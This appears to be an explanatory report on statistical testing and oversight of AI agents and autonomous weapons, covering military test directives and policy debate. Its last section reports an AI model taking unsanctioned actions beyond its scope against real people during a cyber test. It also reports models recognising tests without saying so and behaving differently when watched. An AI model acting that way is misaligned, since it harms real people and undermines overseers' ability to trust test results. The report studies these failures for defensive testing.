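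Most missions never come close to a limit. If only 2% of the 300 missions do, the clean record includes only six such encounters, and the upper bound on the violation rate per encounter is 39%. The 1% bound still holds for future missions with the same mix of easy and hard cases. But if commanders move the system to a crowded area where half of all missions approach a limit, the same evidence would be consistent with violations in up to about 20% of missions. Lowering the bound per encounter to 1% would take 300 encounters without a violation, or about 15,000 ordinary missions, so testers have good reason to stage encounters.

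Small error rates add up over a series of decisions, such as an agent's tool calls. At 0.1% per decision, the chance of at least one error in 200 independent decisions is 18%. Keeping that chance to 1% requires an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 decisions, and demonstrating such a rate would take about 60,000 decisions without an error.

All these figures hold only if the trials are independent, a condition that is easy to violate. Testers might run 30 scenarios ten times each and count 300 trials. If the outcome depends entirely on the scenario, they effectively have 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5%. An AI agent's decisions within one run are also linked, because each result affects the next step. Richard and colleagues warn that such links can make estimates look more certain than they are.

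### Searching near the boundary

Testers can find difficult cases faster with a search program. They choose which conditions to vary, such as wind, speed and reaction delay, and a simulator scores each flight by the drone's smallest distance from the fence. The program keeps the flights that came closest, changes their conditions slightly and runs them again until a drone crosses the fence or time runs out.

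For example, a search might find that a busy processor lengthens the drone's reaction delay from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. At 15 m/s, the drone then needs 39.5 m to stop instead of 35 m, so it can cross the fence by 4.5 m. Random flights might never reveal this if the processor is rarely that busy near the fence.

Search results can't be used as failure rates, because the program picks flights for being close to failure. If it finds 40 violations in 1,000 simulated flights, that doesn't mean the drone has a 4% violation rate. A better search might find 400 with the same drone. A search that finds no violations doesn't justify the 3/n bound either, because its flights are neither independent nor typical of real use.

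To estimate a rate, testers have to sample again. Suppose long delays occur on one flight in 10,000, and 20% of randomly chosen flights with long delays cross the fence. These flights then add one violation per 50,000 flights to the overall rate. This calculation works only if testers know how often long delays occur, and an enemy who learns what causes the delays can make them common.

Searching is harder for AI agents because the boundary is often unclear. In one of Richard and colleagues' examples, an agent proposes two transfers of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A standard method would put both in the class "unit reassignment" and test only one. To guide a search from the harmless transfer to the dangerous one, a score would have to account for the whole battle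 plan.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues studied how well existing test methods suit agents in command and control, the work of directing forces toward a mission. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO military organizations, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. From the descriptions of the practices, they identified eight assumptions about the system under test, and used five fictional command systems to show how agents weaken each one:

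| Assumption | How agents weaken it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can divide behavior into classes and sample each one | Agents combine tools into actions that nobody listed | The two transfers of military units |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to query | A naval system decides which sensors to consult about gaps in its own picture |
| Connections to other systems stay fixed | New tools and agents can join after certification | A country joins a coalition network with its own rules of engagement |
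| Repeated trials come from one stable process | Small early differences grow with each step | Two staffs give a planner the same problem and get different plans |
| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Memory changes behavior while the software stays the same | A naval officer starting a watch inherits the system's inferences mixed with its observations |
| The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder their priorities | A coordination system changes priorities without being asked |
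| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass one another text that they write during the mission | Three valid plans contradict one another |
| A person can supervise the system | Agents produce more decisions than people can examine | An officer approves almost every recommendation |

The assumptions were never perfectly true of older systems either. A missile behaves differently in rain, and its operators get tired. But testers could usually bound the differences, for example by firing in several kinds of weather. Richard and colleagues argue that with agents, the weak point is the inference from test results to behavior in the field. A program can complete every required test and still give commanders little reason to expect the same behavior on a mission.

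The last row also affects how testers should measure a system's questions to people. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when operators reject recommendations, and why. A high approval rate does not by itself prove that operators are careless, as with the permission prompts in Claude Code. Testers could check by planting recommendations that an attentive officer should reject.

### Initiative and delegation

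The coordination system in the table works across several levels of command, turning strategic orders into guidance for lower headquarters and adjusting priorities and resources as the situation changes. Richard and colleagues distinguish command, which sets the intent and starting conditions, from control, which modifies those conditions later. When the system reorders priorities, it takes over part of control, perhaps without any commander having decided to delegate it.

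A tester can't tell from a system's new priorities alone whether it responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, since both can produce the same output. Lower headquarters then receive tasks based on the new priorities, so a misreading can spread before anyone notices it.

Paired tests could help show whether new intelligence caused a system to change its priorities. Testers would run the same situation many times with the intelligence and many times without it. If the priorities change equally often in both sets, the intelligence is not the reason. If they change only when the intelligence is present, the system is responding to it, but someone still has to judge whether the response fits the commander's intent. Richard and colleagues found no standard measure for distinguishing acceptable adaptation from a drifting objective.

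Delegation causes a different problem. In another scenario, a planning system gives supply, strike and intelligence collection to three separate agents. Each agent returns a sound plan and would pass a test on its own, but the plans assume different troop positions and timetables, and the contradiction appears only when the system combines them. Human staffs used to catch such conflicts by talking to one another, but the system has replaced those conversations.

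Testers can't infer that a team of systems is safe from the safety of its members. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker got unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two models together, although each model alone produced them less than 3% of the time. The attacker chose the combination deliberately, so the 43% figure does not predict how a military planning system would behave.

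Testers can study delegation by planting a known error in one agent's message and tracing how it spreads. Suppose the supply agent reports fuel for 60 vehicles when there is enough for only 40. Testers would record which agents repeat the number, whether any question it, and whether it reaches the commander as an established fact. They have to repeat the test many times because ordinary variation between runs can hide the effect. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than that variation.

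### Claims that narrower evidence can support

Richard and colleagues list ten claims that testers might try to support. Besides the enforcement of written rules while a system runs, they consider three kinds of narrow claim achievable if the methods mature:

- the agent is suitable for a particular role under stated conditions;
- testers can recognize a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks right;
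- the variation between runs stays within a measured range.

The claim about roles is based on the operational design domain, a term from driverless cars for the stated conditions in which a system is designed to operate. Testers would sample scenarios from those conditions. Wars are harder to describe in advance than driving, and an enemy has a strong incentive to push an agent outside the stated conditions.

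Testers need a reliable way to recognize a bad sequence of steps. The data migration agent might finish with two correct databases after briefly copying customer records to public storage, and a test that compared only the databases would miss the violation. Language models can judge long records of an agent's steps, but Richard and colleagues cite studies in which the models' verdicts changed when testers reworded the grading instructions without changing the meaning. In another study, changing only the agent's written reasoning, not its actions, raised some models' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using language models as judges for exploration and for sorting cases, but not for certification.

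When testers can't produce enough evidence, Richard and colleagues propose that someone take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty and set conditions under which the approval expires. Officials would then have to keep renewing the decision to field the system.

The analysis has large gaps. It relies on public documents, so classified programs may already have solved some of these problems. Richard and colleagues mostly inferred the weaknesses from the properties of agents and did not test any military system. They also left the recovery of human supervision for later research, though many governments rely on it as their main safeguard. The study is a good guide to what testers need to demonstrate, but it does not measure how often agents in the field exceed their limits.

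### When old results stop applying

An update, a new memory or a new place can make an old test result misleading. After a weapon's initial operational testing, the directive requires appropriate testing of any further change to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers must look for new "operating states" and use simulation and other automated tools where feasible.

The directive defines an operating state broadly, as a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status. Suppose a munition can search, track, attack or abort, and an update adds a fifth state in which it circles after losing its radio link. Testers would have to examine how it behaves while circling and how it enters and leaves that state. The fifth state raises the maximum number of one-way transitions between different states from 12 to 20. The munition might circle correctly but then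 attack a target whose approval has lapsed. The directive says that changes to these transitions may require a new operational test of the whole system.

Comparing two versions takes many trials when violations are rare. Testers need about 2,300 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the violation rate from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. A short repeat of the old test would catch a badly broken update but could easily miss one that doubled the rate.

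Memory is harder to fit into these rules. In Richard and colleagues' naval example, the system carries its conclusions from one watch to the next, and they affect what it does later. Its version number stays the same, so nothing triggers a new test. The directive's definition of an operating state might cover the contents of memory, but an agent that adds a note every minute would then enter a new state every minute, and nobody could test every state.

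One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the system as testers approved it. Engineers would regularly give the copy and the working system the same inputs and investigate when their responses differ by more than the normal variation. They could also delete parts of the working system's memory, one at a time, to see which part caused the difference. A difference does not prove a fault, because the working system may have learned something useful, such as that a bridge has collapsed.

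A system can also become less reliable when neither its software nor its memory has changed. The migration agent might pass every test on a database with English field names and then fail on one with German field names. The directive requires the military services to monitor for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. Before fielding, senior officials must also verify that a monitoring program covers changes in data inputs and use. These rules work only if someone records the original test conditions in enough detail to notice when they no longer hold.

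### Who checks the tests

The directive's testing section applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the department buys it. Testers must run realistic tests against an enemy that adapts, and analyze unexpected behavior. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Quick reprogramming makes it easier to correct faults in the field, but each correction also needs testing.

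The directive gives no numerical pass mark, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. More specific guidance is in a December 2024 department manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and in April 2024 guidance from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office on testing AI within larger systems. Richard and colleagues cite the April guidance on behavior that testers can't trace to any one component, but they find that monitoring practice is still better developed for data than for the behavior of agents.

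Much of the checking depends on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 to oversee the military services' tests. Under the directive, the director oversees the standards for realistic testing and testing after changes, approves test plans for major programs, and decides which new operating states need further tests.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that many of its functions were redundant or nonessential and expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The services still run their own operational tests, but the cut left fewer people outside the services to question a test plan, such as one in which only six of 300 missions came near a limit. The office's duties under the 2023 directive did not change.

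In a June 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the 90-day deadline for rewriting the directive and asked how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgment (Gallego, 2026). The letter contained six questions, with answers due by June 26, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the group developing these weapons had its own staff for preventing civilian harm.

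An enemy would have a plausible motive for provoking the incidents Gallego warns about. If an American weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to US forces. This affects the statistics, because an enemy trying to provoke a violation will create encounters near the limits far more often than they occur in ordinary tests.

Supporters of faster fielding also make the serious argument that delay leaves soldiers without weapons that might protect them, and that the enemy may learn to defeat a system before a long test program ends. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Mike Rounds says that a new policy on this technology can be out of date in six months and that the United States has to respond to what its adversaries introduce. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept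 "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that further guidance, which Hegseth reissued in corrected form in November, aims to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

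Like the case for automatic missile defense, the argument is stronger for weapons that stop an incoming attack than for those that search a wide area for vehicles. Speed and care also conflict less when engineers can run thousands of simulated trials overnight, provided live tests confirm the simulator's results. The services could also field a weapon in a small zone first and enlarge the zone as they gather evidence, as NASA did when it gradually gave the Perseverance rover's planner more freedom.

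Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, told NOTUS that the revision was not a great concern because the military would prioritize reliable weapons. The military does have that incentive, but commanders notice a weapon that fails to attack more readily than one that occasionally attacks the wrong target out of sight. A Senate draft of the annual defense bill would add an outside check by writing some of the directive's testing rules into law. NOTUS reported in June that the draft would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

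### Systems that recognize a test

Everything so far assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. Conventional software can be programmed to behave differently, as when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and cut their pollution only during them. A language model can behave differently in tests without being programmed to, because it may infer from the names, files or tasks it is given that the situation is artificial.

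Suppose an agent recognizes 80% of its tests and always keeps to its limits in those, but breaks them 5% of the time otherwise. Testers will measure a violation rate of 1%, while users will experience a rate of 5%. If testers see no violations in 300 trials, only about 60 of the trials are informative, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 4.9% instead of 1%. Testers can't just discard the other 240, because the agent may not reveal which tests it recognized. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model was aware of being tested at significant rates and did not always say so.

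A test can also overstate how often a model would break rules in use, because a model that treats its surroundings as a simulation may break them more freely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to consider this explanation after Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

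Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 11% to 35%. That wide range applies only to this kind of test, not to ordinary use, where the safeguards are normally on and few people ask the model to break into anything.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently acted against them in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar behavior, though less prominently.

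A mistaken belief about the test therefore can't fully explain the conduct. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports further evidence for this. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make harmful actions less frequent. This evidence is not conclusive, because the recreated test really was a simulation and the model may not have believed the statement. But even a sincere belief would be a poor excuse for a system in the field, because an agent that wrongly decides a real hospital network is part of an exercise can do just as much damage as one that knows it is real.

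Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This is sound advice for a test of limits, because the agent's permission did not depend on whether it thought its targets were real. The action counts as a violation either way, and testers can record the stated belief with it as a clue to the cause.

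Good conduct is harder to interpret, because a system may behave well only when it recognizes a test. Newer Claude models took harmful actions less often in the recreated test, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Both explanations could be true, and a test that the models recognize can't distinguish between them.

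Testers can try to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built scenarios that the models they examined could not reliably tell from real use. But the need for realism limits how difficult the scenarios can be, because a search for difficult cases tends to produce strange combinations of events, which may reveal the test. UK AISI found no sabotage of research by three earlier Anthropic models, and said a key next step was to search for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic. It also cautioned that a sophisticated model might misbehave only when confident of success.

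Evidence from real use avoids part of this problem. Engineers can let an agent propose actions on live work while a person carries out only the approved ones, then compare its proposals with those it made in tests. They can also keep counting blocked attempts once the agent is in service. A runtime monitor that checks every email address works the same way whether or not the model recognizes a test, so testers can establish its reliability separately. They still need to know how often the model attempts something forbidden, because each attempt is another chance for the monitor to fail.
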